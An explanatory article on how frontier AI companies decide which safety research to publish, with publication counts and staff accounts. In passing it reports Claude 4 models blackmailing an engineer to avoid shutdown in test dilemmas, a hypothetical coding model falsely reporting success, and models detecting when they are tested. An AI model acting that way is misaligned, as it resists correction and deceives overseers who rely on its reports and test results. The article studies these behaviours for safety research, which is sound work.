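# Openness and confidentiality of safety research inside frontier AI labs

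## What is safety research at an AI company, and what does it mean to publish it?

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. These companies also do much of the research on making such models safe. They publish some of it, share some in confidence with auditors, governments or each other, and keep the rest to themselves. This division matters to everyone else who works on AI safety, because other companies cannot apply a method that is kept private, and outsiders cannot find mistakes in results they have not seen.

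Safety research is work meant to find, measure or reduce the harm AI systems could do. The harm may come from people who misuse a model, or from a model that pursues something its developers did not intend. Capabilities research is meant to make models able to do more, whether or not it makes them safer. The two overlap in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF to align models, but it also turned language models into chatbots that companies could sell. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic acknowledged a continuing argument over whether RLHF had "really" been safety research, and answered that it had.

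### Five kinds of work

Incident analysis means tracing a failure, in real use or in a test, to its cause. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. They considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, other training had produced it as a side effect, or the safety training had a gap. They settled on the third, as nearly all of the safety training had consisted of chat, while in the dilemmas the model was acting on its own with software tools.

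An alignment technique is a method for making a model pursue what its developers intend. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious one, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in a similar dilemma. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave the reasons for declining brought it down to about 3%. The team then wrote conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the model gives advice. The advice had to agree with the values Anthropic intends for the model, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Training on these conversations worked equally well with far less text, and the resulting model also did better on a separate, broader set of alignment tests.

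Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, whose billions of numbers are set by training, not by a programmer. Anthropic compared its long-term hope for the field to a code review, in which an engineer reads a program to look for faults. One application is the study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make a good test result misleading. Anthropic's interpretability team studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the speaker in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* said the study influenced another team's choice of methods.

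A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could help someone do serious harm. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI-testing non-profit METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk with uplift trials, which compare what novices achieve with and without the model. It also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and asked it questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of biology problems. Such results inform a company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025.

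Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access rules that limit misuse of a model after its release. OpenAI (2025) described teams that write its usage policies, monitor usage and model behavior, act against violations, and pass what they learn to the safety teams working earlier in development.

### Why outsiders cannot do all of it

Outside safety researchers, who work independently or at universities, non-profits and government institutes, can study a great deal through a company's paid service or on models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. But they could not have done some of the work on Claude's blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues ran some of their experiments on the base model, the version that exists before a company trains it to hold a conversation. They filtered training examples with the internal scoring model that Anthropic uses for RLHF,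 and they checked that the improvement survived a further round of reinforcement learning. Paying customers get Claude's answers, but not access to the base model, the scoring model or the training process. Outside researchers also can't do the monitoring that OpenAI described, because it depends on records of what users do, which only the company holds.

In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. It said that its most serious concerns might arise only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It also said that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. All four reasons involve computing power, because a university cannot afford to train a model of that size. The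 argument deserves some caution, since Anthropic also gave it as a major reason for its own existence. The same document contains a partial counterexample. To study deception, Anthropic planned to deliberately train deceptive behavior into models too small to be dangerous, and outsiders can do experiments like that.

### Six degrees of disclosure

Publishing is a matter of degree. Suppose researchers at a frontier lab discover that their coding model falsely reports success on 8% of the tasks it cannot finish. They retrain it on 5,000 examples of honest reports of failure, and the rate drops to 1%. The lab has six options for how much to disclose, from the most closed to the most open.

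1. It keeps the finding internal. Its own staff can rerun the test, apply the fix to the next model and look for related faults. Nobody else knows that there is anything to look for, and a researcher elsewhere may spend months on the same problem. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* draws on accounts from current and former employees to conclude that frontier labs do leave some safety work at this stage, probably in most cases for ordinary reasons such as the effort of writing it up.

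2. It shows the finding to an auditor or a government body under a confidentiality agreement. Given enough access, the auditor can rerun the test on the real model, read the training examples and confirm that the rate fell. Anyone who later reads the auditor's verdict has to take it on trust, and can reuse nothing.

3. It shares the finding with rivals. Engineers at another company can test their own models for the same fault and, if the lab hands over the recipe, retrain them. They will soon know whether the fix works on a different model. They will probably not be able to confirm the original figures, and the public learns nothing.

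4. It summarises the finding in a system card, the report a company issues with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Everyone can now read that the rate went from 8% to 1%, and a customer can ask a competitor for the equivalent number. Without the tasks and the grading rules, though, no reader can tell an honest model from an easy test. Nor can anyone repeat the retraining from a paragraph of summary.

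5. It publishes a paper or a post. Readers can see how the researchers built the tasks, how they graded the answers and which other remedies failed. They can write their own version and try it on a model they control. If the fix fails there, they will not know whether the paper is wrong or the two models simply differ.

6. It adds code, data or model weights. With the code, a reader can run the identical test on any model. With the 5,000 examples, a reader can repeat the retraining. With the weights as well, a reader can reproduce the original result, and might discover that the grading program had overlooked half of the false reports.

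An auditor with access to the actual model can verify more than a reader of the paper can, so results do not become steadily easier to check along this list. However, only the paper and the released materials allow people with no connection to the lab to build on the work.

Publications often fall between two degrees of openness. Kutasov and colleagues described in detail how they generated their training data, so another lab could imitate the technique, but nobody outside Anthropic can rerun it on Claude Sonnet 4. Posts also differ in how finished they are. Anthropic's interpretability team included points in *Circuits Updates* (2026) that were too minor ever to become a paper, and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

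### Early positions on publishing, 2018 to 2023

OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, when it was a young non-profit that published most of its research. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that "we expect that safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing", but that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It stated these as expectations, whereas it used the firmer words "we are committed" about doing the research needed to make AGI safe and driving the broad adoption of that research across the AI community.

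Later in 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment and has never been a frontier lab, went much further. In *2018 Update*, MIRI's director Nate Soares announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety. One reason was that some alignment ideas might also speed up AI development. Soares considered interval arithmetic harmless to publish because it only keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation and speeds nothing up. Probability theory was his example of the other kind of insight, because it cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the methods that can. He thought nobody could predict which kind a new alignment idea would turn out to be, and that this called for delaying publication,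 possibly for a very long time.

The other reasons were practical. Researchers said they thought more freely in closed sessions because they did not have to judge whether an idea was safe before exploring it. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and few outsiders had found the earlier ones useful. Soares also listed the policy's expected drawbacks: fewer chances to find and assess recruits, less feedback from other scientists, slower progress for researchers elsewhere, and donors who could not see what they were funding.

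Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main line of private research had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. This is weak evidence against secrecy, since open research on hard problems fails too. But MIRI had kept the technical details private, so outsiders had little basis for judging why the research failed. By the time of MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute had prioritized public communication and policy over technical research.

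OpenAI applied its Charter's forecast in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text produced at scale, quoted the Charter's sentence about reduced publishing, and called the decision an experiment. In May, OpenAI released a somewhat larger version to everyone and gave the two largest to selected partners who were studying the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explained that this staged release was meant to leave time between versions to analyze risks and benefits.

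OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, with its code and weights, nine months after first announcing it. In the meantime, its partners at Cornell University had found in a survey that people rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also released a program that detected GPT-2's text about 95% of the time, and admitted that this would help adversaries evade detection. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the model was never very dangerous or that the delay helped. By then, others had released larger models anyway.

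OpenAI's chief executive now favours the first reading. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credited the episode with leading to the company's later strategy of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each. The new principles mention collaborating with other AGI developers on serious safety problems, but not publishing research. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, pointed out that they also omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

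In 2023, Anthropic decided what to publish based on the kind of research. It generally did not publish capabilities work, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities, but it said that it had released "a steady stream of safety-oriented research". It had also delayed deploying the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research, until the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic placed a category that it called "alignment capabilities" between capabilities work and the science of testing whether models are aligned. This category covered new training methods, such as RLHF, that make a model safer and are often economically valuable. Anthropic explained why it counted these methods as safety research, but did not say whether their commercial value could be a reason to keep one private.

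## Who decides what gets published at each company?

Anthropic did not explain in its 2023 statement who decides whether work counts as safety or capabilities, or what happens when a researcher disagrees with that decision. At any large company, a paper or post must pass publication review, the company's internal approval process, before release. Most of the evidence about how this works comes from journalists and from current and former staff, and little comes from the companies' published rules. Much of the evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, and some of it rests on one person's experience.

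### Google DeepMind

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relayed that DeepMind's internal policies now included a six-month embargo on certain papers and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. The embargo covered papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic", and DeepMind blocked some other papers entirely.

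The scientists said the changes were meant to protect the company's lead. Google has a particular reason to worry about this, because its researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI then built its GPT models on it. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* linked this history to the new policy. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* traced the change to 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Since then, teams working on the commercial Gemini models have had more resources than research teams.

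A rule against helping competitors would mostly block capabilities research, but the scientists also described refusals that bear directly on safety. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind held back work in which Google's models did worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The unflattering comparisons could concern Gemini's safety as well as its abilities. In one case, DeepMind blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might have looked hostile.

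According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the Financial Times article on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind responded that it handles such findings through responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell the maker of a flawed system first and allow time for a repair before they publish. This addresses the danger that criminals will exploit the flaw, but not the danger of seeming hostile, because a published paper can embarrass a rival even after the rival has fixed the problem.

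In the earlier example, a lab cut its coding model's false reports of success from 8% to 1%. Under DeepMind's reported policy, reviewers could call that fix strategic, since customers want reliable coding models, and hold the paper for six months. If the paper also compared several companies' models before the fix, and the lab's own model came out worst, the reviewers would have another reason to refuse. Yet the comparison is what the lab's customers would most like to see. If the authors removed the comparison to get approval, readers of the paper couldn't tell.

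DeepMind told the Financial Times that it still shares a great deal of research with academia but acknowledged that its policy had changed, so nobody disputes that the rules are stricter. The individual refusals are less certain, because the accounts of them come from people the newspaper did not name, and the many articles that repeated its story add no independent confirmation. ITdaily quoted one of these people as calling a ban on publishing "a career killer for a researcher", and reported that some left directly because of the restrictions.

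Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she could hardly imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. DeepMind's AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins. But her concern was the pace of innovation, and she gave no example of a safety finding that the rules had kept from outsiders.

The Financial Times story has better support from Nicholas Carlini, who had made a similar complaint under his own name a month earlier. Carlini studies how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail. He joined Google Brain in 2018, moved to DeepMind when the two merged, and left in March 2025. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over the past several years, so the tightening must have begun well before the newspaper described it.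 He praised his colleagues and immediate managers but blamed DeepMind's leadership.

Carlini kept publishing throughout this period, so his list of papers would not have shown an outsider that anything was wrong. He said he managed it only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say", a risk few junior researchers could take. His complaint was also partly about what papers may say. He objected to papers that read like a press release or a legal brief, and said the leadership did not share his view. He kept the details of his disputes private, so it is impossible to tell how many of his papers they involved or why they arose.

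Some of DeepMind's safety work is never submitted for review. According to a member of its AGI safety team, other teams do much of the practical work, such as automated attacks on Gemini to find its weaknesses. They usually do not publish it because applying known techniques to a product is rarely enough for a paper. If so, relaxing the approval rules would leave most of that work unpublished.

The company also decides when to issue the safety documents that accompany a new model. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reported that Google opened a "preview" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in the spring of 2025 but did not release a model card, a short form of system card, until three weeks later. The card was six pages long. Calling the first version a preview let Google release it before the safety documentation. A group of British lawmakers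 complained in August that this broke a public promise, and DeepMind stood by its conduct.

The Financial Times article dates from April 2025, and DeepMind may have loosened or tightened its rules since.

### OpenAI

Accounts of publication at OpenAI appear to contradict one another. Most of the accounts below come from *On closed-door AI safety research*, which gathered public remarks and private interviews in 2025.

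| Who | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Calvin French-Owen, former engineer | July 2025 | Many people work on safety, but OpenAI does not publish most of what they do, and should |
| Leo Gao, researcher at OpenAI | Mid-2025 | OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to extinction-level risk |
| Steven Adler, former employee | Mid-2025 | He met pushback on several projects when publishing work that drew attention to such risk |
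| Former policy researcher, unnamed | 2025 | Approval had become harder over a few years, especially for a paper that raised a problem without solving it |
| Former technical employee, unnamed | 2025, about a team that OpenAI dissolved in 2024 | The Superalignment team mostly had freedom to publish |

French-Owen and Gao can both be right, because they were describing different kinds of work. French-Owen saw most of the safety staff working on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack a model. Gao was talking about the much smaller amount of work on whether AI might escape human control. He agreed that most of the unpublished work was on practical risks, and added that OpenAI did not do much work on loss of control in the first place. So even if OpenAI publishes a high share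 of its work on extinction-level risk, that does not mean it publishes a lot of it.

Gao wrote that he had never met pushback when publishing work that drew attention to extinction-level risk, while Adler had met it more than once. But Gao warned against generalising from his own case, since he considers himself unusually willing to ignore what a company rewards. He also believed, from what people he trusted had told him, that OpenAI had probably blocked people from publishing on the subject in some cases, which brings his account close to Adler's. Neither described a particular paper, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers had a good reason.

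OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The team's freedom to publish may have depended on its leaders or on the period, and the team no longer existed by 2025. The former policy researcher, describing a more recent period, said that approval took more steps than before and that it was "much harder to publish things in policy" when a paper presented a problem without a solution. Safety researchers often find a fault long before anyone knows how to correct it, and other companies could start looking for the same fault in their own models if they knew about it. Requiring a solution could delay that, although the requirement would sound reasonable inside a company.

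A dispute over OpenAI's economic research followed the same pattern. WIRED reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI might harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and serving as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a message to staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, it should build solutions as well as publish research on the problems. Economics is not safety research in the sense used here, but Kwon's reply resembles the standard that the former policy researcher described.

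System cards go through a different process from papers because a company writes them for a particular launch. OpenAI doesn't issue one for every launch. It published no safety report when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, because it said the model was not at the frontier. How a company classifies a model therefore affects what safety information outsiders can read.

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026.

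Robinson left because of OpenAI's pace, and he did not accuse it of suppressing research. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted him as saying that the company, rushing from one launch to the next, was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He had come to believe that its practice of releasing models, watching for problems and then fixing them guaranteed periodic failures, and that these failures were growing as the models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly as nuclear plant operators do, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

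One of his warnings affects how far readers can rely on the reports he used to oversee. According to Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), he wrote that models are getting better at detecting tests. A company could then publish all its results and still give a misleading picture of the model. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It also promised not to let its models become more capable than it could safely manage.

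Two days before the essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had broken its "policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company did not disclose who received the information or what it was, so it is unclear whether it was safety research. Press reports did not connect the dismissals with Robinson's departure.

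The dismissals show that OpenAI has written rules on sensitive information and will dismiss safety staff who break them. A researcher who thinks an outside group should see an unpublished finding has to go through the company's procedures, even if the group works on safety and would keep the finding confidential.

### Anthropic

*On closed-door AI safety research* reports a late 2023 interview with a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff. This person said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. The interviewer's impression was that Anthropic decided case by case, weighing the good a paper would do against its commercial cost and the risk that others would use it to do harm, and that it leaned towards publishing.

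In 2025 another lead researcher at Anthropic told the same interviewer that staff were "generally very free to publish". The obstacle this person mentioned was that writing up a result takes time from the next project, so teams "do some calculus" about whether the result would be useful enough to others. If this is typical, researchers make many of the decisions themselves before any manager or lawyer sees a draft, and a finding could stay private without anyone having refused to release it.

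Carlini wrote about Anthropic's approach to publishing shortly before he moved there from DeepMind, after more than twenty hours of conversations with people at Anthropic, from co-founders to junior researchers. He understood that they did not count training the best models or designing products as research, and would not publish that work. In their view, safety should not be a competitive advantage because nobody yet knows how to make models safe, so they published their safety research. He acknowledged that some employees would only apply known safety methods to the product, as DeepMind's product teams do, and saw nothing wrong with that.

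These accounts are more favourable than those from DeepMind and OpenAI, but they offer less evidence. Two come from people who worked at Anthropic at the time, and Carlini described assurances he had not yet tested. He admitted that he had received "some special treatment" and did not know whether others could get the same assurances. He planned to stay for a year and then reconsider, and he advised readers never to trust a company completely. The accounts from DeepMind and OpenAI include several from people who had left and had less to lose by complaining. A fair comparison would also need accounts from former Anthropic researchers, preferably including some whose papers the company had turned down.

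All three accounts are more than a year old. Anthropic has since become much larger and more commercial, and either change could affect how it decides whether to publish a paper.

### Meta, xAI and DeepSeek

Meta built its reputation in AI partly on openness. Its Fundamental AI Research group (FAIR) published widely, and the company let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had begun to require an additional review of FAIR's papers before publication, and that the change had upset researchers there. The change resembles DeepMind's, but it applied to AI research in general, and The Information did not single out safety. Fortune noted that the model card Meta issued with Llama 4 in April 2025 was brief. Open weights partly make up for this by letting outsiders run their own safety tests on Llama 4, but they do not reveal what Meta's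 own staff tested or found.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which drew public criticism from safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. It published a model card the following month, a longer delay than Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This evidence covers only what xAI released and when. It doesn't show who at the company made the decision or whether safety tests were finished by the launch.

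In September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the paper on its reasoning model R1 in the journal Nature. This was unusual, because most companies post such papers on their own authority, after whatever internal review they choose to hold. A journal sends a paper to independent scientists, who can ask for more information before the editors accept it. The review came too late to influence R1's release, since the model had been available for download since January. But in response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek's researchers added technical details that the first version of the paper lacked, including information about the model's training data and safety.

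## How much safety research is published, and how can the rest be estimated?

The share of safety research that a frontier lab publishes is the number of safety projects it has published divided by the number it has carried out. Outsiders can count the published projects, with some difficulty, but only the company knows the total. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have described the share in words such as "most", without giving figures.

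Several researchers have counted the published work, and some report the share of a company's publications that concern safety. This is easy to mistake for the share of its safety research that the company publishes. Suppose a lab completes 100 safety projects and publishes 10 of them, along with 40 papers on other subjects. Safety makes up 20% of its papers, but the lab has published only 10% of its safety research.

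### Counts of published papers and posts

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It defines the term as technical work on building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. A paper counted as a company's if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The researchers searched the companies' websites by hand and used a program to search a public archive of papers for safety terms in titles. They judged each paper by its title and abstract, read further if they were unsure, and assigned it to the one research approach that fitted best.

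The final set contained 80 papers in nine approaches. Thirty-one were about better ways of using human feedback in training and 19 were about interpretability, together more than 60% of the total. Ten were about robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour acceptable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs, and nine were about safety evaluations. The other five approaches had at most three papers each. The researchers also looked for papers on risks from AI systems interacting with each other, and on limiting the damage a misaligned model could do, but found none on either topic.

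An earlier version of the study had only 61 papers because a fault in the code excluded some from the archive. It missed nearly a quarter of the papers in the corrected version, although all of them were public. IAPS, the think tank that produced the study, still gives the old figures of 61 papers and eight approaches on its summary page, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition and automated most of the sorting. They gathered papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 that had an author at one of five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, an open database of research papers, but it had nothing from Anthropic, so they added research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including some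 that Delaney and colleagues had collected. A search for words such as "safety", "privacy", "bias" and "evaluation" in titles and abstracts kept about half the papers, and a language model then rejected about two-thirds of those. That left 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439, with 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

Many of these papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. This reduced the companies' total from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. By this measure, safety and reliability made up about a sixth of the companies' generative AI papers and an eighth of the universities'.

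Researchers cited the companies' papers more, although the universities published more of them. With credit divided in the same way, the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 each, while the universities' 3,578 papers had 78,858, an average of 22. Google DeepMind's papers alone had 69,453, more than those of the four most-cited universities combined. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. Publication decisions at these three companies therefore affect much of what the field reads and builds on.

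Citation totals can depend heavily on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data was missing OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters. The paper is about RLHF, so not all of its citations reflect an interest in safety.

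*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) gives a simpler count, based on the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. A Google language model estimated the probability that each title was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's share of safety titles over time. That share had grown at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but had clearly fallen at Anthropic. The author suggested that Anthropic might be doing as much safety research as before while its product teams posted more.

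*AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a count of published safety research up to 31 May 2026. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the watchdog project AI Lab Watch, compiled the underlying list up to July 2025, and the institute extended it. The list covers research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. It excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (a model's confident false statements) and model cards.

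| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 4 |

The institute found no such publications from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Google DeepMind's count fell in both 2024 and 2025, which fits its scientists' accounts of stricter review. However, it published seven in the first five months of 2026, a faster rate than in any of the previous three years. A few papers more or less would change these comparisons. The people compiling the list also changed in mid-2025, so the newer entries may reflect a slightly different judgment of what counts.

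### Why the counts disagree

Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers from three companies over 31 months. The Future of Life Institute lists 56 publications from the same companies for 2023 and 2024 combined. Strauss and colleagues found 383 from five companies over 63 months, and the extra companies and longer period explain only part of the difference.

Much of the remaining difference comes from how each group defines safety. Strauss and colleagues included privacy, bias, policy and the effects of products on their users, so they would count a study of whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to some ethnic groups. Delaney and colleagues would not, because they were looking for technical work on large-scale risks. Such a study would probably fall outside the institute's definition too.

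The counts also differ in how they treat joint papers by lab staff and outside researchers. Suppose a paper on deceptive models had ten authors, three of them at OpenAI, and a first author at a university. Delaney and colleagues would leave it out unless OpenAI had put it on its website. Strauss and colleagues would add one paper to the companies' total, or 0.3 after dividing the credit. Staff at frontier labs often advise and work with outside researchers, so the rule for joint papers can change a company's ranking.

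Companies also publish findings in different forms. Delaney and colleagues left out research that companies published in forms other than papers, whereas *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compared blog posts from two companies with papers from a third. Its author warned that listing a paper in an index is not the same as giving it a post on the company's main website. DeepMind's index also includes much scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes safety's share look smaller.

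That count also left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place many of its safety posts appear. If Anthropic's researchers moved their safety posts from the main site to the alignment blog, safety's share of the main site would fall even if the company published as much safety research as before. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had started its own alignment blog for work in progress in December 2025, so a future count of OpenAI's main site could miss safety posts in the same way.

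Classifying by title alone causes other errors. A reader or a language model couldn't tell from the title *Teaching Claude Why* that the work is about preventing blackmail. Delaney and colleagues and Strauss and colleagues also used abstracts, which helps, but an abstract may not mention that researchers tested a new training method for honesty as well as usefulness. Reading every paper in full would resolve some of these cases, but it would be slow for thousands of papers, and people would still disagree about work such as RLHF.

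A company can publish more safety research even as safety's share of its output falls. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic published 7 pieces of safety research in 2023 and 20 in 2025, yet *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that safety's share of Anthropic's posts declined over the same years. Both can be correct if its posts on other subjects grew faster. The total matters more to outside researchers who want findings to build on, while the share is better evidence of what a company chooses to show the public.

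### Estimating what is missing

All of these counts concern published work only. To estimate the rest, an outsider needs some independent sign of how much research took place.

#### Output per researcher

The number of safety researchers at a lab gives a simple first estimate of how much research it leaves unpublished. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, and those elsewhere publish 0.6 papers per person per year. At that rate the lab would publish 60 papers a year, so if it publishes 30, another 30 seem to be missing. But if half of its researchers spend their time applying known methods to products, the expected number drops to 30, which matches what the lab publishes.

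Reliable staff numbers are also hard to get. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the number of technical safety researchers at 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. Dividing the Future of Life Institute's 2025 publication counts by these numbers gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 publications per person. However, the author estimated staff numbers partly from the research that each organisation produced. A company that kept most of its work private would therefore appear to have few researchers, and its output per person could look normal. Several readers thought the estimates were too low, and one put DeepMind's team at more than 40.

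Estimates of safety headcount from 2026 are far higher. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people focused on making AI safe among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column. Mentat put OpenAI's share at roughly 200. Dividing OpenAI's nine publications in 2025 by 200 people instead of 15 reduces its output from 0.6 per person to less than 0.05. The larger figure may include people who enforce usage policies or test products, and Mentat noted that the column did not define a safety role.

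The Future of Life Institute asked nine companies how many technical staff their safety teams had. Five returned the survey, but only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without giving headcounts. Z.ai said its team works on immediate product safety, such as classifiers and stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. Z.ai has no publications on the institute's list, but a team like that may have few finished studies to withhold.

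Staff numbers will become a poorer guide to how much safety research a lab does as AI systems do more of the work. The Future of Life Institute quoted a passage from Anthropic's safety framework in which the company expects AI systems to be "responsible for much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment". A team of the same size could then complete many more projects, and outsiders would not know how many to expect.

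#### Gaps and sudden changes

Another approach is to compare the subjects staff work on with the subjects of the published papers. OpenAI's safety staff reportedly work mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, yet Strauss and colleagues found only four papers in their database on moderation and filtering, two of the main ways to deal with such content. This suggests that much of the unpublished work is on these practical risks, but it doesn't show how much unpublished work there is.

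Delaney and colleagues considered which kinds of research a company would have reasons to do even if it never published them, such as improving its reputation, complying with regulations or making its products more useful. On this basis they expected companies to do plenty of robustness research, but they thought it especially likely to stay private because it could help attackers. The ten robustness papers they found may therefore be a small part of the work. This reasoning can correct the ranking of subjects, but it does not produce a number either.

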